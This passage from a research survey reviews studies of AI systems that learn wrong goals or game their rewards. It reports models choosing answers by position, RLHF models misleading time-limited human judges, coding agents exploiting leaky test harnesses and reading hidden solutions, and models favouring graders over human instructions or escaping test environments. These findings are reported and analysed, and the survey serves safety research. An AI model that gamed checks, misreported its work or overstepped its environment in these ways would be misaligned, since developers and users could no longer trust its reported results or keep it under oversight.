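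Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents often kept preferences from the first stage of training even when the second stage no longer rewarded them. Colour mattered more in an earlier maze test from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so we can't assume that the same feature will matter more everywhere. But a simple mathematical model of the training history predicted much of what Brown and Young's agents did, including under types of training it had not been fitted to. If that holds in larger systems, developers could anticipate some wrong goals before seeing them.

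### Training on the levels an agent handles worst

The CoinRun result suggests adding training situations in which the goals call for different behavior, but a developer may not know which situations those are. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines a method that searches for them automatically.

They call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is perfect for the rival goal earns a return on the true goal that is more than *C* below the best possible. All returns lie between 0 and 1. A level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is perfect for the rival goal is also perfect for the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a small share α of the levels in training and a larger share β of those in use.

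Standard training tries to maximise the average return and stops within some tolerance ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the rival goal everywhere can meet this standard. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. In deployment, it can lose more than β*C*. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels and the tolerance is 2%. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.99, which is within the tolerance. If the cheese is away from the corner in 95% of levels in deployment, the mouse's average could fall to 0.05. The theorem shows only that such a policy would score well enough in training, and whether training finds it depends on inductive bias.

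The alternative is to minimise the largest regret. Regret is the gap between the best achievable return in a level, *V*\*(θ), and what the policy π earns there:

min over π of max over θ of [*V*\*(θ) − *V*(π, θ)].

An adversary picks the level θ where the agent's regret is largest, and the agent trains on that level. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 whenever it misses reachable cheese, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels even if they were rare at first. If the policy can see the whole level, the best policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within ε of that standard has a regret of at most ε on its worst level, and therefore on any mixture of levels it meets later. An adversary that picked levels with low returns instead could keep choosing mazes where the cheese is walled off, from which the agent can't learn anything.

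The guarantee holds only if the adversary can reach the relevant levels and the reward is still correct in them. It also covers only levels within the space the developer defined. No adversary can distinguish between goals that agree in every case available for training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge (2026)* gives the example of a system that could learn to predict either correct labels or the labels a human engineer would give.

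Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for comparison. In the first game, the cheese usually lay in a corner of a maze. In the second, it usually lay on a dish. In the third, the agent spent keys to open chests, and only the chests earned reward. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels taught the agent the wrong goal in the corner and chest games until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing ones. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun may therefore not be enough in other games.

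The regret-based methods usually did better. They store levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train on those more often. In the corner game, the agent learned the right goal with all of these methods when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and with some of them when even fewer were. The most advanced method, which also edits stored levels to make new ones, succeeded in all three games even when one level in 100,000 was distinguishing, but only when the researchers gave it the exact best possible return for each level.

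Regret can be calculated exactly in a small maze, where a program can compute the best route, but rarely elsewhere. When it couldn't be, the methods replaced the best possible return with the highest return an agent had ever achieved in the level. This worked badly in the chest game. Distinguishing levels had few chests, so agents seldom got a high return by luck, and the estimated regret stayed low even though the true regret was high. As a result, the advanced method did worse than ordinary random training.

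The other problem was that distinguishing levels were rare, and a method that only replays levels can't use one it has never drawn. Editing levels helped even when training began with no distinguishing ones, provided the edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. But a designer who knows to allow such edits has already partly guessed the rival goal.

### Language models that learned to answer "A"

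The most informative recent test on language models closely resembles CoinRun. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school-level maths problems into multiple-choice questions. They used reinforcement learning to train ten small and medium-sized models, mostly with three seeds each, on 1,266 questions whose correct answer was always option A. They trained control models on the same questions with the options shuffled, then tested every model on 135 new questions in which the correct option varied.

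Many of the models learned to choose A. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% of the test questions right, roughly the same as guessing, while its shuffled control got 67%. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept most of their accuracy under the same training, so they had evidently learned to solve the problems. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1-8B is bigger than some of the models that stayed accurate.

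A low score could also mean that training had damaged the models' ability to do maths, but their written reasoning helps rule this out in some cases. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, correctly worked out that one drink cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but then answered A. A strict check found the correct number in the reasoning but the wrong option chosen in 19% of this model's test answers, while a language model acting as judge put the figure at 66%. These figures are too far apart to give a reliable rate, but either one means that the model could often do the maths and still chose by position.

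The habit also spread beyond maths. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% for the control. After further training with shuffled maths answers, the model still chose A on about 84% of the general questions in two of three runs. A developer who checked only the maths test could miss this.

Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one unusually strong pattern, and real training data are rarely so lopsided. Their training schedule may also have encouraged the shortcut, because the models first practised giving a letter alone, then a letter followed by reasoning, and later reasoned before answering. By then, they had already been earning full marks with a rule that needed no reasoning.

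### Environments built to fail

Most of these environments were designed to produce the failure. No sensible developer would put every correct answer at A, and Shah and colleagues say that many of their own examples reveal little about how likely the problem is in practice. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) went further and built the failure into the model. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues taught a small language model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions marked A and refused those marked B, while "Bob" did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions marked A. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions marked B fell from 40% to zero, because the rewards, though correct, had selected Alice. They present this as proof that such a failure can happen, and say it may not closely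 resemble one that arises naturally.

Traps are still useful for finding out which conditions, such as how often the coin moves, make a failure more or less likely. Natural examples would answer the objection, but they are hard to establish. The agent that followed a bot along the wrong route, described earlier, came from a project that was not designed to produce the fault. Shah and colleagues' other candidate was InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that gave advice on shoplifting despite training meant to make it harmless. It may not count, because OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so their ratings may have favoured the advice.

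The work of D'Amour and colleagues answers the objection better, because they didn't design their pipelines to fail. They describe the pipelines as "production-grade" and found underspecification in every application they examined. However, in a later summary, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) call the two medical-imaging pipelines research precursors to medical applications and note that they had checked them only on randomly held-out data. Medical reporting guidelines have long included tests on data from elsewhere, which might catch some of these problems before a product reaches patients. The results are therefore good evidence about ordinary training methods but weaker evidence about finished medical products.

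Neither kind of experiment gives a failure rate for machine learning in practice. D'Amour and colleagues chose which pipelines to examine and which stress tests to run. They changed little besides the random seed, which probably understates how much behaviour each pipeline leaves undetermined, as they point out. But a wide spread among the trained copies doesn't mean that a high share of them are bad, and counting the bad ones would require a minimum acceptable score for each use. In the designed environments, the researchers chose how often the rival goals led to different actions, so the measured failure rate partly reflects that choice.

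Shah and colleagues suggest a more direct measure: listing features that stayed fixed during training, varying them one at a time, and counting how many of these changes produce the wrong goal. Brown and Young's mazes come closest, but the objects in them varied only in shape and colour. A deployed chatbot has far more fixed features, which its developers would struggle to list.

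## Experiments in which a model is trained on an imperfect proxy

In the experiments above, researchers gave the model a correct reward. Other researchers have tested what happens when the reward is only a proxy, using tasks with two measures of success. They train the model on the proxy and use the better measure only to watch for over-optimisation.

### How far developers can push a reward model

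People can't rate every answer a chatbot gives during training, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how far developers can raise a reward model's score before the answers get worse. The experiment needed too many ratings to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies to predict those labels.

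The researchers optimised a language model's answers against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* selection, in which the model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for the original model and grows as the distribution of answers moves away from it. For best-of-*n*, it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the average gold score *R* follows these curves:

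best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The gold score starts at zero. α roughly determines the early gain and β the later loss, and both can vary with the reward model. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* curve using data with up to 1,000 answers per question, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gold score peaks at 1.00 when *d* = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to about 147 answers. With 1,000 answers, the divergence is 5.91, so *d* is 2.43 and the gold score is 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43), or about 0.95. With 60,000 answers, about 400 times as many as at the peak, the gold score is only 0.66, so the developer has lost a third of the gain.

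Larger reward models had a smaller β, which delays the turning point. In the example, reducing β from 0.25 to 0.2 moves the peak from about 147 answers to about 1,400 and raises it from 1.00 to 1.25. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; reward models trained on fewer did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

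The fall after the peak rules out the simple model described earlier, in which the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues think the main reason is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

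Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted divergence. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further optimisation gains nothing and risks doing harm. The logarithm makes data an expensive remedy. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about a quarter.

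Some newer methods train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements are used as the better measure.

### Abrupt changes as agents become more capable

A more capable agent can also optimize a proxy harder. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, dosing insulin and playing a video game. They trained agents on each flawed reward and scored them on the true one. They made agents more capable mainly by using larger neural networks, but also tried longer training, finer control and better observations. With five of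 the nine flawed rewards, more capable agents did worse on the true reward, and in four of those five the drop was abrupt.

In one of the traffic tasks, for example, the true reward favoured short average journeys, but the proxy replaced journey time with average speed. Small networks let their car merge onto the highway, which slightly slowed the other traffic. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered the merging ones and no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. But the people in the stopped car were stuck, and the average journey became longer. A developer who tested only small networks would have seen no sign of this problem.

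Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward in most of their tasks, including some where the agent was exploiting the difference between the two. The correlation was lower after training than before, but still high. Checking that the proxy and the true reward usually agree would therefore not have been enough to detect the exploitation.

Greater capability sometimes improves a model's behavior under an imperfect proxy. In the video game, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also earned them more points in the game. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found a similar exception in language models. The reward gave credit for some claims whether or not they were true, but models that were better at producing checkable proofs bluffed less. Capability seems to help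 when it makes the reward easier to earn honestly, and to hurt when it makes a loophole easier to find.

### Judges with three to ten minutes

These experiments use software in place of the person the system is supposed to satisfy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Then 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The researchers could check these judgments because other people had agreed on answers to the passage questions without a time limit, and each programming problem had an average of 34 tests.

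The experiments on passages used two reward models, a general one trained on ordinary chatbot users' preferences and a more specific one trained on judgements of similar answers. In the experiments on programs, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests. This realistically imitated the judges, who in a pilot study had relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Change in judges' approval | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that judges approved, before and after |
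|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passages, specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in all three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong answers themselves became more convincing. In its answers about the passages, the trained model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs became harder to read but often passed the judges' tests, which it had not seen in training. One faulty program passed all of its judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3%.

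The judges tried as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes for the passages both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true measure of correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled the judges far less often, which suggests that the proxy caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. Judges with more time or expertise might have done better, but the researchers did not test this.

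### Training on tests that a program can fool

Developers now widely use automatic tests to train coding models, since such tests seem to avoid the weaknesses of human judges. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight (downloadable) models against a leaky evaluator, which a submission could pass by interfering with the testing process instead of solving the problem. They audited the models with a strict evaluator, which ran each solution separately and compared its outputs with the right answers. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder in two sizes, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers used 1,461 difficult programming problems for training and kept 163 for testing.

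In the first version of the experiment, the prompt described the loopholes. The leaky pass rate rose during training in all four models while the strict pass rate stayed near zero, so nearly every pass was a hack. Telling the models not to exploit the loopholes delayed and reduced the hacking but didn't stop it.

In the second version, the prompt did not mention hacking. Instead, the models had already been trained on tens of thousands of synthetic documents that described the loopholes and presented exploiting them as wrong. The leaky pass rate again rose above the strict one in all four models, and the known loopholes accounted for most of the gap. Hu and colleagues inspected 400 submissions that their software had labelled as hacks and found that all 400 were hacks.

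One of the models, trained under a prompt that condemned hacking, still correctly identified the tricks as hacks when asked about them in general. When asked about its own use of them, it often described them as a way to prevent hacking. Training had changed the model's behavior without removing its ability to recognize that the developers would object.

These conditions were close to ideal for producing hacks. Models trained the same way but without the documents rarely passed even the leaky evaluator, so the problems were probably too hard for them to solve legitimately. A model that could earn the reward by writing good programs would gain less from exploiting a loophole.

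Hu and colleagues modelled their experiment on *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They cite it as showing that training on coding tasks can lead a model to hack by using what it already knows about its testing environment. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites the same study as evidence that learning to hack can lead to broad misalignment, meaning that the model also acts against its developers' wishes in other ways. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a weaker effect. A version of GPT-4o that had learned to hack showed no misalignment on the main measure, although the paper reports some misaligned behaviours in further tests of deception. The studies suggest that a learned hack can spread to other behaviour, but not that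 it always does.

### Whether the better measure is good enough

The "true" measure in these experiments is arguably just another proxy. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold scores can differ from what people want. In one of their examples, a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, the gold model gave 0.48 to "A sponge" and 0.55 to a rambling answer about potholes. In the study by Hu and colleagues, when the Qwen models passed the strict evaluator in the second version, they mostly did so by writing the expected answers into their programs.

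Sometimes the choice of true reward is a value judgement. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy and the patient's expected costs as the true reward. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. The researchers counted this as a failure, though a patient who could easily afford the insulin might disagree.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided most of this difficulty by choosing a task with right answers that a computer can calculate exactly. Their model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. There were 124,416 possible situations, few enough for software to find every minimal set of facts that would determine each decision. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the exact score and, separately, on several flawed versions of it.

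Training on the exact score raised that score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. One flawed score checked whether the cited facts were sufficient to settle the decision but did not penalise irrelevant ones. A model trained on it learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts where three would have been enough. The flawed score reached 0.940 while the exact score fell to 0.667. The exact score also fell in repeat runs, though by varying amounts. Over-optimisation can therefore happen even when the true measure is indisputable.

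Other flaws did little or no harm. Training on a score that couldn't distinguish between certain related facts worked about as well as training on the exact score, because the flawed score still usually ranked the better explanation higher. A score that checked only whether the model's decision was right reached its maximum almost at once. After that the model could learn nothing more from it, and the exact score drifted down slightly to 0.714.

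In Zhang's own programming experiment, the imperfect proxy again did little harm. He trained a small model on 250 tasks using either their original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred extra tests per task. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, and roughly half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs. Yet the model trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher on new tasks. The model already wrote these kinds of faulty programs before training, and it did not learn to write more of them. Two other small models gave similar results.

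In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found much the same with less clear-cut tasks in medicine, law and finance. They trained small models using different AI graders, then scored the results with three leading models. Models trained with one inexpensive grader scored, on average, within a point of those trained with the best grader they tried for each task. But a very weak grader left the smallest model worse than before training. Several of the researchers work at Handshake AI. They acknowledge that the three leading models are imperfect judges too.

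A proxy and the goal it stands for can also improve together. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the reward gave partial credit for unfinished proofs that a program was correct. A model could have earned this credit without ever finishing a proof, but the reward and the share of fully verified programs rose together throughout training.

Experimenters choose how much optimization pressure to apply, as well as which measure to use. Zhang's main comparison ran for 400 training steps, and he doesn't claim that longer training or larger models would be equally safe. Gao and colleagues sampled up to 60,000 answers per question, more than most developers would pay for. A fall in performance at that point shows that a proxy has a limit, but not that developers reach it. Developers also can't simply copy a limit from another experiment, because reinforcement learning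 needed much more divergence from the original model than best-of-*n* to produce the same effects. A safe limit for one method could therefore be too high or needlessly low for the other.

### Ways to reduce the damage

Stopping early is the simplest remedy, and the curves show why it works. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy score is still rising when the gold score starts to fall. In the OpenAI experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the original model worked like early stopping. It limited how far the model moved but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. As a rule of thumb, Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

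Another option is to combine several reward models, in the hope that when one overrates an answer, the others will not. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews this work and reports that combinations are more robust when their members differ from the start of pre-training, rather than only in the final stage. Even these don't eliminate reward hacking, because all the members make some of the same errors.

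Adding a different kind of signal may help more. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) proposes combining automatic rewards with human demonstrations, but cautions that this won't always prevent reward hacking. One of its tests uses *Countdown-Code* (2026), an arithmetic task in which the model can tamper with its own test. Models trained only on the proxy soon tampered with the test and stopped doing the arithmetic.

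A developer can also check some answers properly during training. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model's reward rose while its correctness fell. The researchers then adjusted the training using correct labels for a sample of responses, which reversed the trend. Gao and colleagues calculated that collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model in several rounds should raise the final score, assuming the curve stays the same in each round.

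Some checks are possible before training begins. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each flawed score rated the worse of two explanations higher. The score that led to padding did so 21% of the time, compared with only 3% to 5% for the one that couldn't distinguish related facts. Zhang sampled programs from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The count predicted fairly well which tasks would reward wrong programs in training, but could not predict how much the model's ability would suffer.

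## Tests of whether current AI agents do the task or only pass the check

In the experiments above, researchers trained models on flawed checks and recorded what the models learned. Other researchers have measured how often finished models, mostly ones that companies had already released, pass a check without doing the task. They test the models as agents, with tools that let them open files, run programs and work through many steps by themselves. The agent gets a real task, usually in programming, and an automatic check that it could also pass another way.

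A successful hack passes the check just as an honest solution does, so researchers can't count hacks from the check's results alone. Instead, they review a record of what the agent did, make the task impossible so that every pass must be a hack, or leave openings for hacks in the environment and log any use of them. Hacking rates for recent models range from 0% to 100%, and much of that range comes from differences in test design.

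### Reviewing transcripts

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within its rules.

METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The estimate was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) when it discarded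 the runs with cheating. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust, so the cheating also left the model's ability uncertain.

A year earlier, METR had reported that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026, *Hack-Verifiable Environments*). *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports METR's results for several wordings of one request. The hacking rate was 80% with the original wording, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% when the request asked for methods the task's designer probably intended.

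People can't read thousands of long transcripts, so AI models now do much of the reviewing. Rogero describes a June 2026 audit by Cursor, a company that makes coding software, in which an AI reviewer examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a software-repair benchmark. The reviewer judged that the model had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out in 63% of the successful runs.

AI reviewers also miss hacks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested several reviewers on runs that were certain to be hacks. They caught 86% to 89% of the hacks on short programming problems but only 42% to 65% on larger software projects. A reviewer that caught 42% of hacks and raised no false alarms would report a true hacking rate of 50% as 21%.

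### Tasks with no honest solution

Zhong and colleagues could be certain because they had made the tasks impossible. They took two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software), and altered the tests to contradict the written descriptions. For example, if a description asks for a program that recognises prime numbers, an altered test might require the program to reject 7. One version of the benchmark had a single wrong expected answer, and the other had two tests that contradicted each other. The researchers told agents to follow the description, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, so the ideal pass rate was zero.

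GPT-5, tested in October 2025, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong answer.

These rates come from prompts that the researchers had refined to discourage hacking. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate was 92% with looser wording and 1% with the strictest, while o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. But the loosest prompt asked the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests. No program could do both, so an agent that hacked was still following one of its two instructions. Wording mattered less on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.

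Letting agents flag a faulty task for a person and stop had a larger effect there. GPT-5's hacking rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests cut successful hacking to almost nothing, but agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

Anthropic runs similar tests on its own models. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the company's April 2026 safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's hacking rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5%, or 20.0% with an instruction not to hack. The figures for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% with the instruction, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. These rates may not hold for the several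 models Anthropic has released since.

When a task is impossible, an agent that passes the tests has almost certainly cheated. But the agent can only cheat, fail or complain, which is an unusual situation, though it sometimes arises in practice because programmers write faulty tests. A cheating rate measured only on impossible tasks can't show how often an agent cheats when it could have done the work.

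### Openings in tasks that agents can solve

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks that can be solved honestly, such as cleaning data, searching through logs and making programs faster. The environment contained shortcuts, which Thaman describes as typical of public benchmarks and not specially added. Software logged what each agent read and changed, and Thaman used fixed rules to identify hacks. Thaman also checked 100 runs by hand and found three false alarms among the 50 flagged runs and no missed hacks among the other 50.

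Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no detected hacks on the standard tasks, compared with 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman then hardened the environment, mainly by making the checks stricter and limiting access to files. The average hack rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly stayed about the same (83.2% before, 82.8% after). The large differences are more trustworthy than the small ones. Some rates for single groups of tasks are as low as 0.4%, but the sample Thaman describes has only about 60 scored steps per model in each group, so a single hack would give a rate of 1.7%.

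In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth and colleagues planted ways to cheat so that software could detect their use without judging the transcript. They added hidden files and deliberate bugs to 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship. Twelve models each completed five sessions per game, playing the game three times in each session. A session counted as hacked if the agent used a planted hack at least once. On average, models hacked 17.2% of sessions, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. How often a model used one kind of hack was a poor predictor of how often it used another. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, read hidden solutions in 1.8% of sessions but exploited planted bugs in 36%.

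In August 2026, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, moved the method to 89 practical computing tasks. They placed each task's reference solution and tests in a folder that the agent could open, and logged every access. Five models attempted all the tasks under five sets of instructions:

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Warned of an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
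|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The researchers consider the second column of figures the most realistic, because a developer can always ask an agent not to hack but rarely knows which openings exist. That general request roughly halved the hacking rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate went up, but each condition had fewer than 90 runs, so the increase could be due to chance. All the figures are lower bounds on hacking, because the software recorded only hacks that used the planted openings.

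The same researchers ran the other four models on ImpossibleBench and on EvilGenie, another set of programming tests for reward hacking. All four hacked 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks but at most 2% of the EvilGenie ones. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four on the terminal tasks and least often on the impossible ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's hacking rate on one of these tests will hold on another, let alone in ordinary work.

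### Harder tasks draw more attempts

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether agents look for an existing answer even when none is available. Nine models each made three attempts at 20 repairs or additions to three large open-source projects. The real fix for an old fault in such projects has usually been published, so Gui removed later versions from the test environment and blocked the internet. Gui then searched the transcripts for attempts to find the fix or the hidden tests.

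Every model except Claude Opus 4.8 made such attempts, usually after its honest work had stalled. Claude Opus 4.8 showed only one suspicious pattern, on one task, and Gui considers it ordinary engineering for that job. The other eight models were versions of DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax, and the study included no GPT models. On two tiny tasks, no model made any such attempts. One of these tasks was to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice.

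Gui measured difficulty by how much a task's score varied between runs. That picks out tasks that models sometimes pass and sometimes fail, rather than tasks they always fail, whose scores would not vary at all. The results also record which kinds of attempt appeared in any of a model's three runs, so they don't give a rate per run.

Thaman's benchmark provides firmer evidence that agents hack more when tasks are harder, because it made the honest work harder while leaving the available shortcuts unchanged. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder versions, up from 12. The hacking rate rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the second change is too small to be reliable by itself. Roth and colleagues found the same tendency in most of the games they tested at several difficulty levels.

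Gui chose tasks hard enough to trigger hacking, and a rate measured on hard tasks will overstate how often agents hack in general. Suppose an agent hacks on 2% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. If nine tasks in ten are easy, its overall rate is 5.8%, but a researcher who tests only the hard ones will report 40%. The 40% figure is still the relevant one for a developer who does the easy tasks and gives the agent only the hard ones.

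### What should count as a hack

An engineer who finds a fault in open-source software would normally check whether someone has already fixed it. Gui counts a deliberate search for the later fix as hacking, but doesn't count reproducing it from memory. This makes sense for testing whether the model can work out the answer, but less sense as a measure of misconduct, since Gui's account of the instructions mentions no rule against looking. Some of the attempts also probed the boundaries of the test environment, which is harder to defend as ordinary engineering.

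The terminal tasks have a similar ambiguity. The researchers say the note that came with the planted folder indicated that agents should stay out, but it only explains that the folder holds reference solutions and tests. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The software recorded this as a hack, but a user might think the agent made a questionable choice and was open about it. The last two columns of the table avoid this problem because the instructions explicitly ruled out the behaviour. Most models also have their lowest rates in those columns.

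It is also hard to tell whether an agent exploits a loophole on purpose. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weak player may trigger a bug in a game by accident. Their counts show only that an agent used a loophole, but that makes its score unreliable whatever the reason.

### A learned goal or a shortcut in the moment

These results may mean that training has taught models to pursue the score itself. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, hacked 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, whose later training used reinforcement learning, hacked 13.9% of the time. The gap fits the training experiments described earlier, though reinforcement learning may not account for all of it because the models' later training also differed in other ways.

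The most direct evidence comes from a July 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Rogero summarises. The researchers trained o3 on statements about what users, developers and the grading program each preferred, then tested whether it followed human instructions or the grader when the two conflicted. It strongly favoured the grader, and this preference grew as training went on. Rogero also reports that OpenAI models that left a test environment and attacked outside systems in July 2026 were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests.

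The other reading is that an agent takes a shortcut when doing the task properly is hard and the rules are vague, without having a general aim of scoring well. This would explain why a specific prohibition stopped nearly all the hacking by most models on the terminal tasks, and why GPT-5 hacked far less when it could flag a faulty test. It also fits the weak agreement between tests, since a model that pursued high scores everywhere should hack often in all of them, unless some loopholes were much harder to find than others.

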